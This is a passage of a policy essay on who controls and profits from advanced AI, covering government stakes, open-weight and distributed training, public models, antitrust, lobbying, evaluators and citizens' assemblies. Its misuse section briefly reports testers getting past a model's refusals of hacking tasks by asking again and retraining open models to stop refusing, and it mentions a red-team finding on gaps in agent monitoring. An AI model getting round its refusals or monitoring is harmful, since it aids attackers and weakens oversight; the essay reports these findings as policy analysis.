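A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to regulate it leniently. As Leddy reports, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that the government can't be a neutral owner because it also buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. Suppose regulators blocked a dangerous model and its developer's value fell by $200 billion. A government fund with a 50% stake would lose $100 billion, while one with a 5% stake would lose $10 billion.

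The larger stake creates a stronger conflict of interest, but Sanders's bill partly addresses it by requiring the public's representatives to put safety and other goals ahead of profit. A small stake without voting rights would give the government a reason to want higher profits but no new power to restrain the company. In either case, keeping the regulator separate from whoever manages the shares would help.

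Public ownership could also centralize control further. Cato Institute (2026) warns that both Sanders's and Trump's plans could become vehicles for state control. Rival boards now run the leading AI companies. Under Sanders's bill, one commission would hold half the votes at each of them, and if it decided by simple majority, four people could decide how to cast those votes. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the commission's representatives have the same goals.

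This commission would still be more accountable to voters than today's boards are, because voters elect the president and senators who choose its members. But its independence might not last. In 2026, Roll Call reported that firings had left an election commission with no members. A president who controlled the AI commission could gain influence over every leading developer.

*AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) favors wider private ownership over government ownership. Giving people their own voting shares would avoid the commission, but 340 million small shareholders would find it hard to act together, and founders with large blocks of stock could keep control. People who needed money might also sell their shares to the rich. Many Russians sold their privatization vouchers cheaply in the 1990s, and a few people ended up owning much of the country's industry.

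Non-voting shares would spread income without giving the government more power, but they would not change who controls AI. Congress could instead divide the voting shares among several funds and let different groups, such as states, unions and citizens, choose the managers. The managers would find it harder to agree on a policy for AI, but no president could take over all the funds by replacing four commissioners.

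## Whether decentralized designs would spread power and gains

A public wealth fund would give citizens a stake in a few powerful AI companies. Supporters of decentralized AI would rather leave those companies with less power in the first place. They use the word "decentralized" for at least four designs:

- Anyone may download and run an open-weight model.
- In distributed training, many owners pool their computers over the internet to train one model.
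- A university, government or public computing center builds a public model and lets others use it.
- In a multi-owner system, specialized AIs that belong to different people or companies divide up the work.

A model can combine these. Switzerland's Apertus, for example, is a public model with open weights.

| | Who can profit | Who decides | Who owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs it or builds on it | The developer decides what to release, and users decide what to do with it | Anyone with enough chips, often a cloud company |
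| Distributed training | Contributors, if they can charge for the model | Mostly the organizers | Contributors |
| Public model | Whoever builds on it | Researchers and officials | Usually the state |
| Multi-owner system | The owner of each AI | Each owner, and whoever connects the AIs | Possibly many owners, possibly one cloud company |

### Open-weight models

An insurer that downloads a model can run it on its own servers, adapt it and keep it indefinitely. The developer can't raise the price of that copy or take it away, but it still decides how to train the next model and whether to release it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

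Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them using a common index on December 3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

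How far open models lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. These comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the companies' real lead may be longer.

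People who can choose between models often choose open ones. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Price probably explains much of the open models' popularity, and OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls their adoption "brutally concentrated" because only the most successful ones attract many users. Open weights therefore let many people hold copies, but a few developers, most of them Chinese, decide what the leading open models are like. Americans in the RAND survey who worried about Chinese leadership in AI may not find this reassuring.

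### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by a community of volunteers from training runs that giant cloud companies split across several of their own sites. One company still controls the whole run when it is split this way.

The chips in a data center exchange updates after every training step, but volunteers' home internet connections are much too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over the internet would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed. Participants can instead train separate copies of the model for up to several hundred steps before exchanging compressed updates. Or the organizers can split the model so that each computer holds only some of its layers and passes its results to the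 next.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest run of this kind, which used separate copies. Anyone could join without permission, but the organizers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few households own. The finished model did about as well as Llama-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on nearly twice as much text.

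In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model instead, which let people with ordinary gaming hardware take part. Over 40 days, 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model about an eighth the size of Covenant-72B. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system was 63% as efficient as a data center, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same training.

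These runs are still small. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of text. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model released in January 2026, took about 12 times as many, GPT-5 about 140 times as many and Grok 4 about 1,000 times as many, though it calls the last two estimates speculative. In late 2025, the computing power used in the largest internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organizers would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware. The company Prime Intellect trained a model over the internet but later used a single cluster of 512 chips for INTELLECT-3.

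Distributed training could still spread ownership in a way that open weights don't. In Agora's design, each contributor holds only a piece of the model and nobody has the whole, so contributors could charge for its use and share the income. With open weights, anyone can take a copy without paying the people who made it. But Agora's contributors would presumably earn in proportion to the computing power they supplied, so someone with 100 graphics cards would get 100 times as much as someone with one, and a laid-off clerk with none would get nothing.

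Decisions are also less widely shared than the hardware. In the Agora run, a single gatekeeping program admitted participants and assigned them their work, and Pluralis, the company behind the run, hosted the services that saved copies of the model and monitored progress. Contributors could leave if they disliked the company's choices, but the design gave them no vote on what the model should learn.

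### Public models

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, training code and details of its data. About 40% of that data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. The supercomputing center describes an improved version, Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio (CSCS, 2026).

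Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, and the project's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive migration documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Singapore's national AI program adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. But an engineer at a company that uses Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus in a service answering residents' questions, hadn't yet found it good enough for client projects.

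Apertus's developers say they aren't trying to compete with the leading companies. That is reasonable for a translation service, but a country that relied on Apertus for everything would give up a lot of capability. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, so catching up would mean spending much more or taking computers away from other scientists.

A public model can also depend on private or foreign suppliers. Apertus trained on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and SATW's *Compliant by design* notes that Switzerland was fortunate to buy them before the United States restricted exports. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an American project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. The foundation of Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, made the project's largest run possible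 by donating computing power. A donor can have influence without interfering, because the project may need another gift for its next model.

Public ownership also doesn't automatically give the public a say. Researchers decide what goes into Apertus, and Swiss voters can influence them only through the politicians who fund the universities, though they can also inspect the model.

### Many AIs with different owners

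An insurer could use one company's AI to read medical bills, another's to look for fraud and a third's to answer customers. If the company that sold the fraud checker raised its price, the insurer could replace it without changing the other two. Mozilla gives examples of specialized AI that no large company was likely to build. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand makes speech models for the Māori language, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

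A system like the insurer's needs something to pass work from one AI to the next, and whoever owns that connection could favor some AIs over others. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different AI models. Stripe may run it fairly, but a developer that depends on OpenRouter for customers would have to rely on Stripe to do so. The AIs may also share a cloud provider or be built on the same open-weight model, in which case one outage or hidden flaw could affect all of them.

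The design also depends on specialists being worth using. Carvalho argues that AI gives companies more room to gain market power than earlier machines did because one system can do so many kinds of work. If one general model reads bills, finds fraud and answers customers better than the three specialists do, the insurer will probably buy the general model. Specialists have a better chance when they have data nobody else can get, as the Māori broadcaster does.

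### Why supporters want to spread AI out

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares AI to the early web, when one company tried to control how people got online and an open community stopped it. He argues that people who own their AI don't need permission to use it and can build things that no company would rent them. Avraham and colleagues add that an enormous number of privately owned chips sit outside the data centers where training now happens. If the owners of those chips could contribute them to training, the few companies able to assemble a large cluster would make fewer of the decisions about AI.

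Vitalik Buterin's case is more about safety. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. When attack is easier than defense, frightened people look for a powerful authority to protect them. Buterin wants better defenses partly because they would make decentralization possible by letting people live safely without such an authority.

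In *Plurality* (2024), written with many collaborators, the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue for technology that helps people with different views cooperate. They reject both rule by experts with powerful AI and a world in which individuals simply own their technology and trade with one another. One example of the technology they want is Polis, an online tool used in Taiwan. Participants vote on one another's statements, and the software identifies statements that win support from groups that usually disagree. A million people with copies of the same model would still need a method like this to agree on a common rule for using it.

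### A free model in a concentrated economy

Suppose a model as good as any closed one becomes free to download, but a few companies still own most of the hardware and the platforms through which businesses reach customers. An insurer uses the model to replace a clerk who cost $1 a claim. Chips and electricity cost 10 cents a claim. Because hardware is scarce, the insurer's cloud provider can charge another 30 cents. Most people find insurance through one company's AI assistant, and that company charges the insurer the equivalent of 25 cents a claim to appear in the assistant's recommendations. If insurers compete, the remaining 35 cents reaches policyholders as lower premiums.

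The table compares this with two simpler cases. The amounts are invented and show what happens to the clerk's former dollar, in cents.

| | One closed developer, plentiful hardware | Free model, scarce hardware, one platform | Free model, plentiful hardware, competing platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer's profit | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardware owner's rent | 0 | 30 | 0 |
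| Platform's charge | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Policyholders | 0 | 35 | 90 |
| Clerk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The free model eliminates the developer's profit, and policyholders gain even in the concentrated economy. But more than half of what the developer would have earned goes to two other powerful companies. In Carvalho's scenario without lasting protection for AI developers, profits similarly move to companies that sell applications. For policyholders to get all 90 cents, the country would also need more hardware and competing platforms, which releasing a model can't provide.

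A clerk whose work AI can do may be worse off under a decentralized design than under a monopoly. In Jackson and Kanik's economic model, competition among AI suppliers cut replaceable workers' pay more than a monopoly did, and giving away an AI model is an extreme form of that competition. Decentralization could therefore please customers and business owners while making the people most likely to lose their jobs angrier.

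Some current evidence is more encouraging about hardware. Mozilla found that the best model that can run on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a capability index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. An insurer that can manage with the weaker model could buy a server and stop renting. Open models also tend to cost less to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calculated an average cost of $6.12 with China's GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

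A free model still takes work to run. Developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into actual use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common difficulty, cited by 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing, followed by security and compliance, maintenance, and the complexity of running the system. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. A large insurer can hire people to handle these problems more easily than a village shop can.

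The insurer can choose which model to use and change how that model treats claims. The cloud company decides whom to rent to, and the platform decides which insurers people see. A policyholder who thinks the insurer's AI rejects too many claims can download the same model, but downloading it doesn't change the insurer's copy, though it might help the policyholder write a better appeal.

Governments gain more power from a free model than individuals do. Carvalho warns that AI companies could one day put pressure on a country by cutting off access to critical applications, much as a national strike would. A country with its own copy of a good model would have much less to fear if it also had enough chips to run it, but without chips it would still need someone else's permission to run the model.

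### Misuse and unenforceable limits

A company with a closed model can monitor users, ban them and fix weaknesses in its safeguards. Once it releases the weights, it permanently loses those options, because anyone can copy the model to a private computer and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without retraining it, just by asking again.

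AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The model used security fixes that Firefox's developers publish before all users have received them.

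Supporters reply that defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic in the same article answers that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

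The lag also gives defenders some warning. If a closed model finds a new kind of weakness in January, and open models can't do the same until June, software companies have five months to fix it. That helps protect a browser that updates itself, but it's much less useful to a hospital with old equipment. It would help even less if a model made biological weapons easier to build, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than the lag. Buterin's plan to strengthen defenses is sensible, but it makes releasing powerful models safer only if the defenses are in place before the models are released.

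Some people would release most models but hold back those with dangerous abilities. That would preserve many of the benefits, since translating documents and processing claims don't require expert hacking skills. But a general model may have both useful and dangerous abilities, and somebody would have to decide which models are too dangerous to release. The leading companies could use safety as an excuse to suppress free competitors if they made that decision, while a government would gain some of the central power that decentralization is meant to avoid.

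Agreements to slow AI down would also be harder to enforce. A waiting period in American law wouldn't bind Moonshot in China, and Americans could download whatever it released. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for hacking risks doesn't yet cover open models.

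Distributed training could eventually get around limits on large data centers. Suppose governments required a permit for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of that. But if training runs over the internet kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach the limit in less than two years. Growth may well slow, but volunteers have assembled large networks before. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a project for simulating proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days.

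No single participant could shut down such a run. That protects it from a president or chief executive who wants to take it over, but also from a legislature with a good reason to stop it. Buterin recognizes this problem. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he considered going beyond legal liability, if it wasn't enough, by requiring industrial AI chips to get weekly approval from several international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could withhold approval and cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two. So a supporter of decentralized AI was willing to consider central control over the hardware, provided that no one government or company could use it alone.

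### Whether people want decentralized AI

There is very little evidence that the public prefers decentralized AI. The options in the RAND survey didn't include models that anyone could run. Ramamurti's respondents liked the idea of every citizen owning an equal share of AI systems, but a citizen can own shares in a centralized company. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, so even people who know the technology well don't seem to think they must choose between them.

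Other surveys suggest that decentralization could be unpopular if people thought it was dangerous. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, safety mattered about four times as much as whether governments or companies made the rules. Most Americans in the AP-NORC poll also wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but the government can't monitor or withdraw a model on a private computer. People who trust neither party to handle AI, however, might be glad that no president could control every copy. Neither group has had much reason to think about the question yet.

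Businesses and smaller countries have clearer reasons to support open models, which lower prices and make it harder for a supplier to cut anyone off. Decentralized designs may do more to win over these elites, whose resistance could matter, than to reassure a clerk who needs an income or a voter who fears that nobody could stop a dangerous AI.

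## Whether political reform could make concentrated AI power acceptable

A country could leave advanced AI under the control of a few companies or one government but give other people more power to check them. This wouldn't itself compensate laid-off workers, but it would address the objections of people who have no say. It could also make promises to share income more believable by making them harder to break.

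| What the reform limits | Examples | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Blocking mergers, making companies sell access on fair terms | Who owns the companies |
| Political influence | Disclosing lobbying, public money for campaigns | Influence that comes from being indispensable |
| Decisions made alone | Independent directors, outside evaluators, court review | Harmful decisions that break no rule |
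| Government abuse | Approval by the legislature, bans on some domestic uses | Abuse by companies |

### Competition policy aimed at power

Carvalho thinks competition authorities judge mergers too narrowly. Since the 1970s and 1980s, under the influence of economists at the University of Chicago, they have mostly asked whether a merger would hurt consumers. That was a reasonable question about the 2020 merger of Sprint and T-Mobile, which reduced the number of American wireless competitors from four to three. The merger might have raised prices, but it could hardly threaten democracy. Because an AI company might threaten democracy, Carvalho wants regulators to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, the 1890 act whose main author, Senator John Sherman, compared one person's control over an industry to "a kingly prerogative."

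Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A market split equally among five companies scores 2,000, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 2,800. But if an AI developer bought a power company and a trucking company, the score might not change in any market, even though the developer would control much more of the economy.

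Carvalho therefore suggests measuring control across markets as well. Suppose an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor can now direct companies worth a combined $300 billion but has a claim on only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho would also look for companies that many others can't do without. Nvidia is an obvious candidate, with about 92% of the market for specialized graphics chips, according to the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025).

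Regulators could also leave a dominant company intact and require it to serve everyone on fair terms. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) considers how the European Union's open-internet rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, might apply to AI. A similar rule could forbid an AI company from cutting off an insurer for also buying from a rival. Regulators could go further and cap prices, so that the company charges 15 cents for work that costs it 10 cents, instead of nearly the dollar a clerk used to be paid for it. But the company would still need to refuse dangerous customers, and it might use safety as an excuse to refuse inconvenient ones.

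Competition law can also hinder safety. If three developers agree to delay a dangerous model, they may be protecting the public, but they are also acting like a cartel. ProMarket's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the industry has asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies can coordinate their self-regulation. An exemption that covered safety tests and release dates but not prices would be less risky, especially if a regulator attended the meetings.

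Carvalho accepts that regulators must weigh limits on power against the harm to innovation, and shouldn't punish companies just for succeeding. Even a well-designed competition policy would mostly help customers, who could switch suppliers or pay less. It wouldn't give citizens a vote. In Jackson and Kanik's model, competition also makes replaceable workers poorer than a monopoly does.

### Legislators chosen by lot

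Carvalho proposes filling some legislative seats and some minor offices by lot to give ordinary people more direct power. Ancient Athens chose councils, juries and minor officials this way, and several countries still choose juries at random.

Carvalho distinguishes between governing competently, which benefits everyone, and settling conflicts between people who want different things. Legislators chosen by lot may have less expertise, but he expects AI to make human expertise less important. He also expects the conflicts to get much worse as a narrow elite tied to the AI industry tries to make government serve its own interests.

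Citizens chosen by lot don't need campaign donations, so a company can't influence them by threatening to fund an opponent. Suppose a legislature has 80 elected members and 20 chosen by lot, and the elected members oppose a bill to restrain AI companies by 45 to 35. The bill would still pass if 16 of the 20 citizens supported it. But a company could offer those citizens jobs after their terms, and voters couldn't punish them for accepting. Legislators who relied on AI for expertise would also depend on whoever supplied it, unless they could compare advice from rival models.

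Carvalho also wants democracies other than the United States to develop AI systems that they own and control, so that they could resist American pressure and tax AI companies at home. He argues that the United States would benefit too, because weakened allies might drift toward China and because an attack on American data centers would do less damage if allies had their own. But his examples from Denmark, India and Japan all involve Nvidia, so those governments would have more control over the models than over the supply of chips.

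### Lobbying and elections

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture. Much of that capital goes into fixed assets. A company that has spent $10 billion on data centers can't easily move them or use them for something else, so it may find it worthwhile to spend millions to defeat a law that would leave them idle. The paper warns that AI's effects on workers and capital may strain democracy unless governments gradually introduce policies to counter those effects.

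Gradual reform may be too slow if the industry's influence grows quickly. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post that models whether reform can keep pace with that influence, notes that the Sherman Act took six years to pass after public pressure began and reports that OpenAI's lobbying grew sevenfold between 2023 and 2024. The lobbying increase started from a small base, and the model's results depend on its assumptions, but a law could well pass after the companies have become strong enough to weaken it.

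AI industry donors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 election campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Rival donations may stop one company from getting everything it wants, but they also make politicians more attentive to AI companies than to ordinary workers such as clerks.

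Congress can't simply cap super PAC spending, because the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* protects it. Congress could require more disclosure or help candidates raise money from other sources. New York City, for example, matches small donations to participating candidates at eight to one, so a $10 donation can be worth $90. Matching helps candidates compete, but it doesn't reduce what a super PAC can spend against them.

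Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* also recommends strengthening unions and giving workers a say in how employers use technology. A union at an insurer could bargain over how fast AI replaces clerks. Workers' representatives on an AI developer's board would have less reason to help those clerks, because they would represent engineers whose pay may be rising.

### Evaluators and state laws

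Outside evaluators can make it harder for an AI company to hide a danger. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

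These arrangements can change how a company behaves. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test in which two outside researchers found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its AI agents during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. But evaluators who can publish a warning may still be unable to stop a release. And an evaluator who found that a model was safe but would put a million clerks out of work would have no reason to object.

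State laws add legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. The two laws should make it harder to conceal an accident, but they don't require a company to share its profits, lower its prices or let the public vote on a release.

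Regulators also usually know less than companies about what a model can do. An introduction to research on AI's political economy from NBER, an American economics research organization, asks when auditing how companies build models works better than regulating the models' inputs or outputs. Without an answer, a legislature could create an audit that looks impressive but checks the wrong things.

### Limits on governments

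A president could still use AI against opponents. To limit this, a legislature could ban some domestic uses and require its own approval before police or soldiers used AI for mass surveillance or crowd control. If each approval expired after a year, officials would have to persuade legislators to renew it. Courts could hear complaints from people the government had targeted and from companies it had punished for refusing to help.

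Emergency exceptions can weaken legal limits on government power. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the US Army as police, but the Insurrection Act lets the president deploy troops at home in some circumstances without a new vote in Congress. Legal limits also depend on soldiers and officials refusing illegal orders, and AI may replace those people. A government could build the limit into the AI system, for instance by requiring codes from both a judge and an official chosen by the legislature. That would help only if the president couldn't replace the software or both code holders.

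### Asking the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a set of written principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if members of the public wrote the principles instead. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and location, but excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI.

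Participants used Polis, the online tool also used in Taiwan, to submit 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, leaving 275. Polis sorted participants into two groups by opinion. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it, so a large group couldn't easily overrule a small one. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723, while one with 99% and 50% scored 0.495.

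The researchers kept 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and trained one model on each set of principles. The model trained on the public's set showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

Nobody had to follow the public's principles. Anthropic later added one from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution, but the company decided which one to add. The researchers decided which statements a model could learn from. They removed one about reporting illegal activity, for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. Participants had no vote on when to release Claude, what to charge for it or who should receive the profits. Huang and colleagues compared two models, so their results don't show whether taking part made people more willing to let Anthropic control AI.

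EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly whose members considered broader questions. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a survey, 177 were available, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. They met for four days in November 2025, heard from experts and politicians, and approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

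No authority has to adopt the proposals. But participants came away with a more favorable view of AI, according to an exit survey that 39 of them completed. Taking part may have reassured them, or they may have learned more about AI. They may also have been unusually willing to listen, since they had volunteered two weekends. EPFL, the organizer, also had an interest in the result. It is one of the two universities behind Apertus, and the assembly recommended long-term funding for AI research, naming both as examples. Participants nevertheless rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

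A government can also use an assembly to make an existing policy look popular. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents for three weekends to discuss AI. Petit and Oleart observed this panel and an earlier European one on virtual worlds, and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that both had built support for policies favorable to large technology companies while leaving little room to challenge them. The Belgian panel did call for more investment in AI. But according to Press Club Brussels, it also raised concerns about deepfakes and the environment that European policy didn't adequately address, so the organizers evidently didn't control everything participants said. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the panel's nine messages as a general direction, not specific measures, so a politician can easily welcome them without changing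 any policy.

Some people want assemblies to do much more. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens’ assembly on AI and digital technology in June 2026. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that an assembly representing humanity, independent of companies and national governments, set the pace of AI development. An assembly could decide how much danger people should have to accept. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that it would be less suited to working out why a model had failed, which takes specialized knowledge and might reveal dangerous information. Landemore's assembly would also need governments to enforce its decisions, including governments that opposed them.

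### Whether being heard is enough

Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people may accept principles they disagree with if a fair process produced them. Psychologists have found some support for this. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had an experimenter set work goals for students. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the process fairest, but those who could speak only afterward, too late to change it, still thought it fairer than those who couldn't speak at all.

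People can think a process is fair and still reject its result. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson and colleagues compared the effects of fair procedures and favorable outcomes in a series of experiments. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. Psychologists have also found that giving people a chance to speak can backfire when they think nobody is listening.

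A laid-off clerk may therefore appreciate a hearing and still vote to ban the next data center. Having a say probably helps more on questions where people have opinions but little to lose, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, and it may also help when two outcomes are about equally good for someone. None of these studies involved a technology that could take away most people's work, so they may overstate what a fair hearing could achieve with advanced AI.

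A binding vote is different because it can change the outcome. If an assembly could delay a model until its developer agreed to pay for retraining, the clerk could get retraining as well as a hearing. People might also be more willing to accept a powerful company if they knew they could stop it later. Researchers could test this by showing people descriptions of an AI company that randomly vary whether citizens can advise it, veto its decisions or do neither.

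### Who would pass the reforms

The people who would have to enact these reforms often benefit from the current arrangements. The economist Paul Krugman argues that AI is arriving in a strongly oligarchic America, and that the progressive taxes and tougher regulation of earlier decades would probably have contained its harm. Carvalho expects AI companies to resist through lobbying, lawsuits and "cognitive capture," in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. He thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elites, or on one group of elites taking their side.

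Politicians may accept limits on a power that their opponents could soon hold. Suppose a party gains 10 from the power to use AI for domestic surveillance when it governs, and loses 20 when its opponents govern and hold that power. With a 50% chance of winning the next election, it expects a net loss of 5 and should vote to abolish the power. With an 80% chance, it expects a net gain of 4 and should keep it. Reform is therefore easiest when nobody knows who will win. With a Democratic Congress and Trump still president, a limit that took effect only after the 2028 election might be easier to pass than one that bound Trump immediately, though it would leave two more years without protection.

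Companies can use the same reasoning about rivals. An executive who has called for regulation may accept evaluators if every competitor has to admit them too. But all the leading companies would lose from a price cap, and none could take comfort in a rival being more restricted. The checks adopted so far fit this pattern. Evaluators and incident reports make companies disclose more, but leave them in control of most decisions and with nearly all their profits.

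Voters can sometimes pass laws without their legislators. Californians, for instance, could use a ballot initiative to strengthen SB 53. But Americans can't pass federal laws this way, and they would need a federal law to limit how the president and the armed forces use AI.
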